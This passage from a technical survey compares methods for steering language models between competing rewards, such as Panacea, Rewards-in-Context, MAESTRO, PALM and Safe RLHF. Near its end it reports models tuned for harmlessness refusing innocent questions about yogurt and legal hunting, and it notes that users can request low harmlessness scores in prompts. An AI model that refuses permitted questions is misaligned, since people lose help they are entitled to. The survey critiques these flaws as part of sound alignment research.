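Training on intermediate weights can find responses that combining separately trained experts would miss. In a small example from the paper, a prompt has three possible responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two rewards. The last is best for any user whose weight on the first reward is between 0.25 and 0.75. As in the similar example for multi-objective decoding, no mix of the experts' predictions can produce this balanced response if the experts train without a KL penalty. In an experiment on this problem, CLP found the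 balanced response and Rewarded Soups did not. Mixing predictions can work with a KL penalty, but Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee for imperfect experts weakens as the experts' probabilities overlap less.

CLP still maximises weighted sums, so it has no reason to produce a balanced response that no weighting favours.

### Concise and detailed summaries

The main tests used T5 models with 220 million parameters to summarise news articles. One reward measured whether the article supported the summary, and it favoured concise summaries. The other two measured similarity to a reference summary and overall quality, and both favoured longer, more descriptive ones. The experiment therefore resembles the choice between a short answer and a complete one.

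Wang and colleagues compared CLP with Rewarded Soups and with *prompt conditioning*, in which a single model receives the reward weights in its prompt and, like CLP, trains on random weights. With two rewards, CLP and prompt conditioning largely beat Rewarded Soups. Full-CLP and attn-CLP covered a wider and more even range of trade-offs than prompt conditioning or logit-CLP, whose results tended to bunch together. With three rewards, Rewarded Soups did best for users who cared about only one reward, as expected, because it then uses the expert for that reward. Full-CLP did better at all the intermediate weights tested.

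Larger versions, with 770 million parameters, then summarized 2,000 articles, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries. It compared them on conciseness when the weights were 0.8 for factual support and 0.2 for quality, and on overall quality when the weights were reversed.

| Version | Change in win rate against prompt conditioning | Change in win rate against Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|
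| Full-CLP | +11.6% | +4.9% |
| Attn-CLP | **+16.5%** | **+9.5%** |
| Logit-CLP | about even | −3.1% |

Attn-CLP did best, although it mixes fewer parameters than full-CLP. The judge evaluated only two settings, both with strong preferences, so the result shows that CLP responds well to such preferences but not whether its middle settings produce good medium-length summaries.

Prompt conditioning needed about 60,000 training steps to show a clear range of trade-offs, compared with 10,000 for full-CLP. Its results collapsed to a single point with a 60-million-parameter model but spread out much better with 770 million parameters. Both models are very small by current standards, so the comparison may understate how well prompting works.

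Parameter mixing is also less practical for a busy service whose users want different balances. CLP mixes the parameters once per set of weights and then runs as one model, which is about twice as fast as combining two models' predictions. But Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that building a new mix for every query requires a lot of computation.

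Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, found a more compact way to put the weights into the parameters. Their method adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + Σ σ_j u_j v_jᵀ + s · Σ w_i u_i v_iᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix, and each pair of vectors u and v defines one simple change to it. The first sum has eight changes that apply to every user, with learned strengths σ_j. The second has one change for each objective, with the user's preference weight w_i as its strength, and s is a learned scaling factor. Changing the balance therefore changes only a few numbers per matrix. In tests on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness with a LLaMA-2 model, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 17,097, against 13,519 for Rewarded Soups, and its results were spread more evenly. When both methods learned from pairs of responses instead of reward scores, Panacea's lead was smaller,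 at 0.177 to 0.171.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, but the theorem assumes that the model can reach the best possible result for every set of weights at once. The main practical question is whether one model can do this. They also tested up to ten objectives, including humour, formality and conciseness, and found that Panacea had a larger advantage over Rewarded Soups than it did with three. Those tests measured how well the model imitated text that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written in each style, so they provide little evidence of whether the answers were good.

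### Asking for a score

A model can also receive the balance as text. SteerLM, a method from 2023, labels existing responses with scores for several attributes, then fine-tunes a model to produce each response from its prompt and labels. When using the model, the operator writes in the desired scores. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model predicts the labels, on a scale from 0 to 4, and a 70-billion-parameter one is trained to write the responses.

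*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in this training checks whether a new response has the requested scores. The paper presents SteerLM 2.0, which samples several responses from the first model and trains a second model to favour those that better match the requested scores. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on conditioning models during pretraining, still includes SteerLM-style labels among its comparisons.

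In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to trade-offs between rewards. They scored every response in a dataset with several reward models, put the scores on a common scale and wrote them into the prompt to one decimal place. They then trained a LLaMA-2 7B model to reproduce each response given its scores. Bad responses are useful too, because the model learns from them what low-scoring responses look like.

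Ordinary datasets contain few responses that score high on both of two conflicting rewards. Yang and colleagues therefore had the trained model write 20,000 more responses, asking for the maximum score on every reward except one, for which they requested a random score. They discarded any response that fell below a threshold on every reward and trained on the rest.

The user still thinks in preference weights, so the system has to translate them into target scores. With N objectives, the rule is

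target_i = max_i, if w_i ≥ 1/N

target_i = min_i + N · w_i · (max_i − min_i), otherwise

where min_i and max_i are the lowest and highest scores for reward i in the training data. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the system asks for the maximum on the first reward and a score 40% of the way up the range on the second. For equal weights, it asks for the maximum on both. There may be no such response, and the model has to guess what one would look like. Even so, this rule worked better than asking for scores in direct proportion to the weights.

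Rewards-in-Context produced better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups or separately trained models in Yang and colleagues' tests. It took 153 hours of processor time, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for five separate reinforcement learning runs. But it learns by imitation, without directly searching for responses that score higher. Gupta and colleagues later found that its results soon stopped improving with further training.

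Target scores also make misuse easy, because anyone who can edit the prompt can ask for a low harmlessness score. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend additional checks and filters.

### Rewarding the model for following the weights

Gupta and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, put the weights themselves in the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". For each prompt, the model writes two responses, and reward models score both on every objective. The response with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the other the rejected one, y⁻. The model then trains on the pair with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

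−log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Gupta and colleagues' method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model π₀ as the baseline.

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. If the prompt gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, the first response has the higher weighted score, 0.78 to 0.46. If the weights are swapped, the second has the higher score, 0.64 to 0.42. The model learns to use the weights because the preferred response changes with them. A pair in which one response is better on both objectives doesn't help it learn this, because that response is preferred whatever the weights.

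With PaLM 2 models, MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and ordinary reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt. Averaging the parameters of experts trained with DPO gave higher scores than MO-ODPO at the extremes but worse compromises. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the other methods'. Its lead was smallest over reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt, which suggests that much of the benefit came from putting the weights there. Gupta and colleagues note that the weights can guide the model's behaviour but not guarantee it.

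*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which is meant to make the model's behaviour follow the weights more closely. MOC maximises the weighted reward but adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty disappears only if the average rewards are close to 0.8 and 0.2. This target is strange because a reward model's scale is arbitrary, and MOC can penalise a response for scoring higher than requested. MOC still did well in tests with Llama models. Its hypervolume for humour and helpfulness was 14.2, against 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context, and training a 7-billion-parameter model needed only one NVIDIA A6000 card.

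He et al. also checked whether raising a weight always shifted the results in the right direction. For both pairs of objectives, the results of MOC and of separately trained models followed the order of the weights perfectly. Rewarded Soups came close, and Rewards-in-Context was less reliable. A perfect order does not mean that the steps between settings are even or noticeable, and no human judges took part.

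### Why the choice of training weights matters

All these methods have to decide which weights to train on. Researchers usually draw them from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to generate random shares that sum to 1. With two objectives it has two parameters, α₁ and α₂. If both are 1, every split is equally likely. Smaller values favour extreme splits and larger ones favour even splits. The effect is large:

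| α₁ and α₂ | Share of draws in which one objective gets less than 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 4% |

Gupta and colleagues found that the best setting depends on the task. In dialogues, where the goals were helpfulness and harmlessness, too many extreme splits taught the model only two modes, one helpful and one harmless. In summarization, too many even splits made the model write nearly the same summary regardless of the weights. They used 1.0 for the dialogues and 0.7 for the summaries.

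Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a similar reversal on dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Of the three settings in the table, 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the range of results collapsed. A setting of 0.5 restored that range. Developers cannot easily tell in advance which setting a new pair of goals needs.

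Average reward can also hide poor results for some users. Suppose 10% of the weights are hard to serve. If a model gains 0.1 points on the other 90% and loses 0.1 on the hard ones, its average rises by 0.08, but the users who were already worst off get even worse results. Lee and colleagues prove that such a change raises the average whenever the hard weights make up less than half of the draws.

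### MAESTRO: training against an adversary

The MAESTRO method changes the distribution of weights during training. Each prompt opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A short system text then defines each objective and instructs the model to give more priority to those with higher weights. The reward for each response is the usual weighted sum of the reward models' scores, using the weights from the prompt. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty trains the model to increase this reward. The network needs no special layers, and the user changes the balance by editing one sentence in the prompt.

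An adversary chooses which weights the model trains on. Writing J_w for the average weighted reward when the prompt states the weights w, the complete problem is

max over θ, min over α of E_{w ~ Dir(α)} [ J_w(π_θ) ]

The model's parameters θ try to raise the average reward, while the adversary adjusts α to make it as low as possible. It does this by drawing more of the weights for which the model currently earns little. In each round, it looks at eight responses and updates its parameters by

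α_i ← α_i · exp( −η g_i )

where g_i estimates how much the average reward would rise if α_i did, and η sets the step size. If prompts with a high weight on humour have been earning low rewards, g_i for humour is negative and its α_i goes up. The model then trains on 64 responses with weights from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues limit how narrow the distribution can become, because an adversary that always picked the single worst set of weights would jump from one to another and neglect the rest.

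The adversary compares each response's scores with those of the others in the batch so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. But the model trains on raw scores, so the meaning of "50%" still depends on the scale of each reward model's scores.

On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed settings for both pairs of objectives. The improvement was modest for harmlessness with helpfulness and much larger for humour with helpfulness. These results are good evidence against using a single fixed setting everywhere, although a finer search might have found a fixed value that worked about as well for each pair.

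Another weakness of the adversary is that it looks for low rewards, which are not always a sign of poor training. In the example with policies A, B and C, a user with equal weights can get at most 0.65, while users with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on succinctness can get 0.76 and 0.78. An adversary would keep pushing training towards the middle even if the model already served everyone as well as possible. Lee and colleagues did find the lowest rewards near the middle. An adversary that looked for the largest gap between actual and achievable reward would avoid this problem, but it would need an estimate of the achievable reward for each set of weights.

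*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to MAESTRO, which deliberately concentrates training where the model's reward is lowest. During training, a small network sets the weights for each prompt, and its updates favour weights that the model can follow easily. This may make training steadier.

### Cost and quality

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with earlier methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows the average hypervolume over five runs (higher is better) and the processor time needed for the harmless–helpful pair on an NVIDIA A100. The two dialogue pairs use BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly risky questions, and the third pair uses summaries of Reddit posts.

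| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary quality–faithfulness | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **8.87** | **1.48** | **8.95** |
| Eleven separate runs | – | – | – | 101.94 |

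MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs. On the dialogues, its lead was much larger than the variation between runs. On the summaries, its hypervolume was almost the same as that of Bone Soups, and both Bone Soups and Panacea had higher average weighted scores than MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without its final extrapolation step, because the published code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Omitting the step may have put Bone Soups at some disadvantage.

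The humour–helpful result is the most relevant to the trade-off between short and complete answers, because the humour reward favours brief, casual replies and the helpfulness reward favours thorough ones. MAESTRO also did better for its worst-off users on this pair, with a lowest weighted reward of 1.08, compared with 0.67 for Bone Soups.

Eleven separate runs took about 9.3 hours each. Rewarded Soups needs two such runs, and MAESTRO needs one. If one run is still enough as objectives are added, MAESTRO's advantage will grow, because Rewarded Soups needs another expert for each new objective. But that run may have to be longer to cover more combinations, and the paper's tests include at most three objectives.

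Comparisons between methods depend on the details of the experiment. Panacea had beaten Rewarded Soups in its own paper but fell behind it on all three pairs here, and Rewards-in-Context lost its large compute advantage. Lee and colleagues had to write their own versions of Panacea and MO-ODPO. Their MO-ODPO barely responded to the weights, which they attribute to their setup, since the original work used a larger model and trained it for longer. Each method ranks first in its own paper, so a result that holds across several papers is more trustworthy than one from a single table.

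### New reward models and new goals

To test whether the methods had merely exploited errors in their reward models, Lee and colleagues rescored the harmless–helpful answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead on both dialogue datasets, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods that use reinforcement learning. This is probably because Rewards-in-Context learns what answers with a particular score from a particular reward model look like, which helps little when a different model does the scoring.

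The test also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness reward model that affected every method. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model had rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. Setting the weights more precisely would not have helped, because the original harmlessness score measured something close to unwillingness to answer.

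Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner test because, they argue, refusal is the right answer to its prompts. One of their own examples makes this doubtful. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model gave a plain list when all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence, which seems a sensible compromise. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused, although hunting is legal in many places.

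Because the weights enter as text, the same model can receive an objective it has never trained on. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it to balance humour and helpfulness, changing only the opening instructions. They also tried the reverse. The trained model's results covered a range four to five times wider than those of the base model, which had learned from example responses but had no reinforcement learning on weighted rewards. The trained model had apparently learned something general about following percentages. The transfer was a fairly small step, though, because helpfulness appeared in both pairs and the opening instructions described the new objective in words.

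This comparison depends heavily on the base model. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, released in 2023, follows detailed instructions poorly. Wang and colleagues had already found that prompt conditioning improved as models grew, and a current model might vary its answers much more from the prompt alone. Training against an adversary could still help such a model, but the fourfold to fivefold advantage is weak evidence of how much. Xu and colleagues use newer Qwen3 models, but only with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

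Lee and colleagues also limited answers to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which leaves little room for a quick reply and a full explanation to differ. Reward models did all the scoring in the main comparisons, so it is unclear whether a reader would notice the change from "60% helpful" to "70% helpful", or would have chosen either number.

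## PALM: how few policies a library needs

Developers can test every policy in a small library before release, but they cannot test every setting of a conditioned policy, which accepts any preference weights. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) ask how small a library can be. Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), builds a library that contains a nearly optimal policy for every set of weights. The library's size depends on the number of rewards and the accuracy required, and does not grow with the number of users. A provider has to store, serve and check every model, and Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's remark that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

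### What the guarantee promises

For preference weights w, let J_w(π) be a policy's average weighted score, minus its KL penalty if there is one, and let opt_w be the highest value that any policy can reach. A library meets the guarantee if, for every w, its best member satisfies

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt_w − δ

Here ε is a proportional loss and δ is a fixed one. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a user whose best possible score is 0.8 gets at least 0.75. If both are zero, the library is a convex coverage set as Hayes and colleagues define it. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) had already relaxed that definition by allowing a fixed loss. PALM adds a limit on the number of policies and accounts for the KL penalty, which older methods usually leave out.

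### Training only where it might help

PALM first replaces the infinitely many possible weights with a finite grid. This works because a policy trained for weights w also serves a user with similar weights v. If s_i is a policy's average score on reward i, the user loses at most

Σ (w_i − v_i) · ( s_i(π_w) − s_i(π_v) )

In the earlier example, policy A scores 0.9 for succinctness and 0.3 for completeness, B scores 0.65 on both, and C scores 0.2 and 0.9. B is best at equal weights. For a user who puts a weight of 0.3 on succinctness and 0.7 on completeness, the formula limits the loss from using B to 0.14. The actual loss is 0.04, because C scores 0.69 and B scores 0.65.

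An evenly spaced grid is coarse for small weights. With steps of 0.1, a user who gives a reward a weight of 0.05 may get a policy trained with twice that weight. PALM therefore uses proportional steps, which shrink as a weight approaches zero. Each weight starts as 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1, with at least one weight equal to 1, and the algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The proportional steps stop at α because they would never reach zero. With two rewards, α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, the grid has 13 points. The weight on the first reward is 0, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43, 0.5, or 1 minus one of these values.

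The paper's first version trained a policy at every grid point. The revised version uses a *lazy search*, which trains a new policy only where the existing ones might fall too far short of the optimum. The search relies on opt_w being a convex function of the weights, so between two weights where the optimum is known, opt_w cannot rise above the straight line joining the two values.

Suppose the search has trained for the two extremes and found A and C, each scoring 0.9. The line between these scores is flat, so no policy can score more than 0.9 at equal weights. The best policy in the library scores only 0.6 there, so a much better one might exist. The search trains a policy for equal weights and finds B, which scores 0.65. At a weight of 0.25 on succinctness, halfway between 0 and 0.5, the limit is now 0.775, the average of 0.9 and 0.65. C already scores 0.725 there, so with a tolerance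 of 0.05 this weight needs no training run.

The gap is still too wide around 0.35, where the limit is 0.72 and the library reaches 0.65. A run there produces C again, which adds nothing to the library but shows that nothing better exists nearby. After this fourth run, all 13 grid points are within the tolerance.

*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used a similar search, training next at the weights where an optimistic estimate left the most room for improvement. It also warned that nobody can give an upper bound on the quality of the approximation when a deep network does the learning. PALM has the same problem because its limits assume that every run finds the best policy. If the run at equal weights had stopped at a score of 0.60, the calculated limit at 0.25 would have been 0.75, and C would have looked closer to the optimum than anyone had shown. Kim and colleagues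 note that the guarantee still holds with imperfect training if ε and δ are increased to match, but a developer would have to know how imperfect the training was.

### Dropping the policies that add least

The search usually trains more policies than the library needs, so PALM removes some of them. A policy *covers* a grid point if its score there is close enough to the limit, and PALM tries to cover every point with as few policies as possible. This is the set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly when there are many policies, so PALM uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the policy covering the most points still uncovered. By a known theorem, the number of policies picked this way exceeds the smallest possible number by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) applies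 the same theorem to a related problem.

In the example, a pruning tolerance of 5% keeps all three policies. A tolerance of 10% removes B, because A or C comes within 10% of the limit at each of the 13 grid points. Between grid points the loss can reach 11%, so the guarantee includes an allowance for the grid's spacing. For a user with equal weights, the score falls only from 0.65 to 0.60. But B was the only policy whose answers were both fairly short and fairly complete, so removing it is more than a small loss for a user who needs both qualities, even though the weighted sum falls only slightly.

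### A loose bound on the number of policies

Kim and colleagues prove that the library never needs more than

d · ( 2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α) )^(d−1)

policies, where d is the number of rewards and μ and α now set the overall accuracy. For two rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this allows about 557. For four rewards it allows about 86 million.

The guarantee behind these numbers is also weak. With two rewards and no KL penalty, the theorem allows a user to lose 20% of their best possible score, plus 0.06 times the largest total score that any policy achieves. In the example that total is 1.3, so a user whose best possible score is 0.9 is guaranteed only 0.64. B scores 0.65 whatever the weights, so a library containing only B would satisfy the theorem. The proof shows that the library's size doesn't depend on the number of users, but it gives little idea of how many policies a real system needs.

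### Three policies for brevity and helpfulness

Kim and colleagues' first experiment measured this for brevity and helpfulness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. A reward model scored helpfulness. The brevity score was 0 for a wrong answer and 1 minus the length divided by 256 tokens for a correct one, so a correct answer of 64 tokens scored 0.75. They then drew 20 new sets of weights at random, trained a separate policy for each set, and measured how far the library fell short of that policy. The table shows the largest shortfall, averaged over five repetitions of PALM's training.

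| Policies in the library | PALM | Evenly spaced weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **7.8%** | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| 2 | **2.5%** | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| 3 | **2.3%** | 4.5% | 6.4% |

PALM's single policy did better than an evenly spaced library of two policies, each a specialist. Adding a second policy to PALM's library brought most of the remaining benefit, and a third hardly helped. Kim and colleagues' brevity reward already includes correctness, which may be one reason a single policy served all the weights so well.

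A shortfall of 2% may still matter. Kim and colleagues rescaled helpfulness from a range of about 36 points to a range of 1. With three policies, the largest absolute shortfall was 0.0136. If all of that were lost helpfulness, it would be about half a point on the original scale. When two answers differ by half a point, a reward model of this kind predicts that people would prefer the better one about 62% of the time.

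The lazy search also saved little training here. Finding a library of three took between 6 and 13 runs, and 13 would have covered the whole grid. The evenly spaced library took only three runs. Searches with a looser tolerance took four or five, but the final libraries of three all came from searches with the tolerance set to zero. For this task, PALM mainly saves serving costs, and a provider that can afford to serve ten models could train ten at evenly spaced weights. MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' conditioned policy, takes only one run but has no comparable guarantee.

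### More rewards and larger models

Two further experiments used 7-billion-parameter models. Training so many of these would have been too expensive, so Kim and colleagues used multi-objective decoding (MOD) to produce the policies from existing experts. The fourth experiment again trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but with ArmoRM, a reward model that gives 19 separate scores. Kim and colleagues built the library on four of these scores: coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score called Prometheus. They compared all 2,380 sets of four from a pool of 17 scores and chose the set whose scores overlapped least.

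With four rewards and 16 possible starting values for each, the finest grid had 14,911 points. The search needed 11 or 12 training runs to meet its tolerance at every point, and pruning left five policies.

| Rewards | Policies in the library | Policies tried in the search | PALM | Evenly spaced weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 4 | 8 | **0.04%** | 1.0% | 53.2% |
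| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 6 | 14 | **0.00%** | 1.0% | 26.3% |
| Four of ArmoRM's 19 scores | 5 | 11–12 | **6.8%** | 14.6% | 41.3% |

In the MOD experiments, the "best" score for a set of weights is the score of MOD's own output at those weights, and MOD only approximates the best policy. The near-zero shortfalls therefore show that a few MOD settings can replace all the others, but they don't measure how far MOD itself falls short of the best policy.

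The last row is better evidence because Kim and colleagues trained real policies there and set the zero point of each score at the starting model's average. A shortfall of 6.8% therefore means that the library delivers roughly 93% of the improvement that separate training would bring. Shortfalls in the other tasks can't be read this way because zero doesn't represent the starting model's average. Over three repetitions, the library's shortfall ranged from 5.5% to 8.0%, while that of the evenly spaced library stayed above 14%.

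Kim and colleagues also tested the ArmoRM libraries on preferences over all 19 scores. With three policies, the largest shortfall was 16.7%, compared with 14.2% on the original four scores. But half of the 100 test preferences gave no weight to the other 15 scores. Kim and colleagues had also left verbosity out of the pool from which they chose the four, so they never searched for policies that differ in answer length.

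With two policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, evenly spaced weights did slightly better than PALM, with a shortfall of 5.3% compared with 5.4%. Kim and colleagues also ran PALM's search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid to see how much its special grid contributes. On the ArmoRM task with five policies, this gave a shortfall of 9.8%, compared with 6.8% for PALM and 14.6% for evenly spaced weights without search. For helpfulness and harmlessness with three or four policies, the two grids did equally well. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by training several candidates on any reasonable grid and keeping the ones that differ.

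### Why evenly spaced weights waste policies

As the example with A, B and C showed, equal steps in the weights can change behaviour by very unequal amounts, so an evenly spaced library may store nearly the same policy more than once. In an evenly spaced library of five policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, two were not the best choice for any of the sampled weights.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with all its weight on the second reward answered that it was not wrong, then advised avoiding unnecessary suffering. The policy with equal weights gave almost the same answer, plus a few garbled words. PALM's library instead had a third policy, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which answered that killing animals for fun is generally considered wrong.

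The third answer is different, but it is probably not what a user with those weights wanted. It does not lie between the other two answers, since the policy with all its weight on the first reward produced the answer that it depends on one's perspective. If the weights follow the order in which the paper names the rewards, the policy with all its weight on harmlessness produced an answer approving of killing for fun, while a policy with much less weight on harmlessness produced an objection. A library can cover the reward scores well and still offer choices that make little sense to the user.

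### Libraries that don't depend on weighted sums

PALM's guarantee covers only users whose preferences are a weighted sum, so PALM has no reason to keep a policy like D from the earlier example, at (0.5, 0.55), which no weighting selects. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, avoid preference weights altogether. Their method, HaM, trains several policies together to make their joint hypervolume as large as possible. For two policies and two objectives, the quantity to maximise is

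a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) · min(b₁, b₂)

where a and b are a policy's scores on the two objectives. The first two terms reward good policies, and the last one penalises overlap between them. For A and C this gives 0.27 + 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.39. Adding D would raise it, so HaM has a reason to learn such a policy.

For each objective, HaM scores a policy on how well it imitates the dataset responses that the reward model rated highly, measured by the probability it gives them. The policies share one network and differ only in the last layer, so five of them take little more memory than one. The formula has one term for every group of policies, so it has 31 terms for five policies and more than a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an approximation that takes less computation but did not need it for their small libraries.

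They compared five HaM policies with Rewards-in-Context and with models trained on fixed weighted sums, using OPT models of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. HaM's front was better than both everywhere for harmlessness and humour, but for harmlessness and helpfulness it clearly beat both in only one of three set-ups. Each point on these fronts is one policy's score on one cluster of similar prompts, so part of the spread may come from differences between prompts. HaM also does not guarantee any particular user a good policy, because the hypervolume can be large even when some preferences are badly served.

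In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), Kim, Moondra and some of the same colleagues had earlier built libraries with guarantees for another kind of preference. They consider a policy that affects several groups of people and a decision-maker who is unsure how to combine the groups' interests. Their library covers a whole family of rules, from the plain average to the welfare of the worst-off group. The worst-off rule is close to the preference of a user who judges an answer by the lower of its two scores. But according to the 2026 paper, the earlier guarantees do not carry over directly to fine-tuning language models.

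### Coverage measured by human votes

Reward models scored the answers in PALM's experiments on everything except brevity, which a program calculated from an answer's correctness and length. PALM also used these scores to choose its policies, so a library could cover the reward models' errors as thoroughly as it covers real preferences. Moondra and colleagues, who include two of PALM's authors, applied the idea of a small library to human choices instead. They took about 89,000 votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages, from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompt. They looked for a small set of models where most votes are served reasonably well by at least one model in the set. Six models chosen this way covered twice as many votes as the six at the top of the overall ranking.

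Voters' preferences differed much more by language than by type of task. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but came last when only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages counted. This supports the idea that a few well-chosen models can serve people whom a single ranking misrepresents. It is weaker support for PALM itself, because the 52 models were finished products from different companies, and nobody had trained them to represent different balances between goals such as brevity and completeness.

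## Safety as a limit and not a weight

The methods described so far treat harmlessness as one more goal to trade off against the others. A user of the model that Lee and colleagues trained can write "0% harmless, 100% helpful" in the prompt, and PALM is meant to provide a nearly optimal policy even for someone who gives safety no weight. Letting users choose the weights this freely is fine for goals such as brevity and humour, but it is a serious fault when someone asks how to build a bomb.

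*Constrained optimisation* avoids this by maximising one objective while keeping another within a limit. The limit is a minimum for something people want, such as completeness, or a maximum for something they don't, such as harm.

### A floor under completeness

Policies A, B and C from the earlier example score (0.9, 0.3), (0.65, 0.65) and (0.2, 0.9) on succinctness and completeness. Suppose an operator wants the most succinct policy with a completeness of at least 0.5. A's completeness is too low, and B is more succinct than C, so the operator picks B. The operator could also let users keep their weights but offer them only B and C. Someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on succinctness would then get B instead of A, which lowers their weighted score from 0.78 to 0.65. Even a weight of 1 could not push completeness below 0.65.

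With three policies, the operator can simply check the list. A language model has far too many possible policies for that, so developers use a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which works like a price on breaking the limit. In the example, training would maximise

succinctness + λ · (completeness − 0.5)

and raise λ whenever completeness is below the floor and lower it, though never below zero, whenever completeness is above. At any given moment this is an ordinary weighted sum. The difference is that the algorithm sets the weight and the operator sets the limit.

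A and B tie when λ is about 0.71, equivalent to a weight of 0.58 on succinctness. Below that value, training favours A, which breaks the floor. Above it, training favours B, which more than meets the floor. λ can therefore keep crossing 0.71 while the policy swings between A and B. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, lists poor compliance and oscillation as common faults of these methods. Like weighted sums, they can also be unable to select the right policy. If D, at (0.5, 0.55), replaced B, it would be the right choice under this floor, but no value of λ would select it.

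### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Their 70 annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. An annotator could rank a detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" as more helpful and a refusal as safer. Pairs of annotators agreed about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall judgement.

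The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings, together with the safe and unsafe labels, trained a *cost model* C, which gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. The labels give the scores a meaningful zero point, which a limit needs and rankings alone cannot provide. A cost of −3 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 5% that annotators would call the answer harmful.

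Dai and colleagues wanted a cost of at most 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

maximise J_R = E[ R(y, x) ] subject to J_C = E[ C(y, x) ] + d ≤ 0

where d makes the limit stricter. With a Lagrange multiplier, this becomes

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −J_R + λ · J_C ]

Training alternates between improving the model's parameters θ and updating the multiplier by

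ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C

where α sets the step size. If λ is 1 and α is 0.04, an average cost 5 points over the limit raises λ to 1.22, and one 5 points under lowers it to 0.82. The algorithm divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so a multiplier of 1 gives the two goals equal weight and a multiplier of 3 gives three quarters of the weight to avoiding harm.

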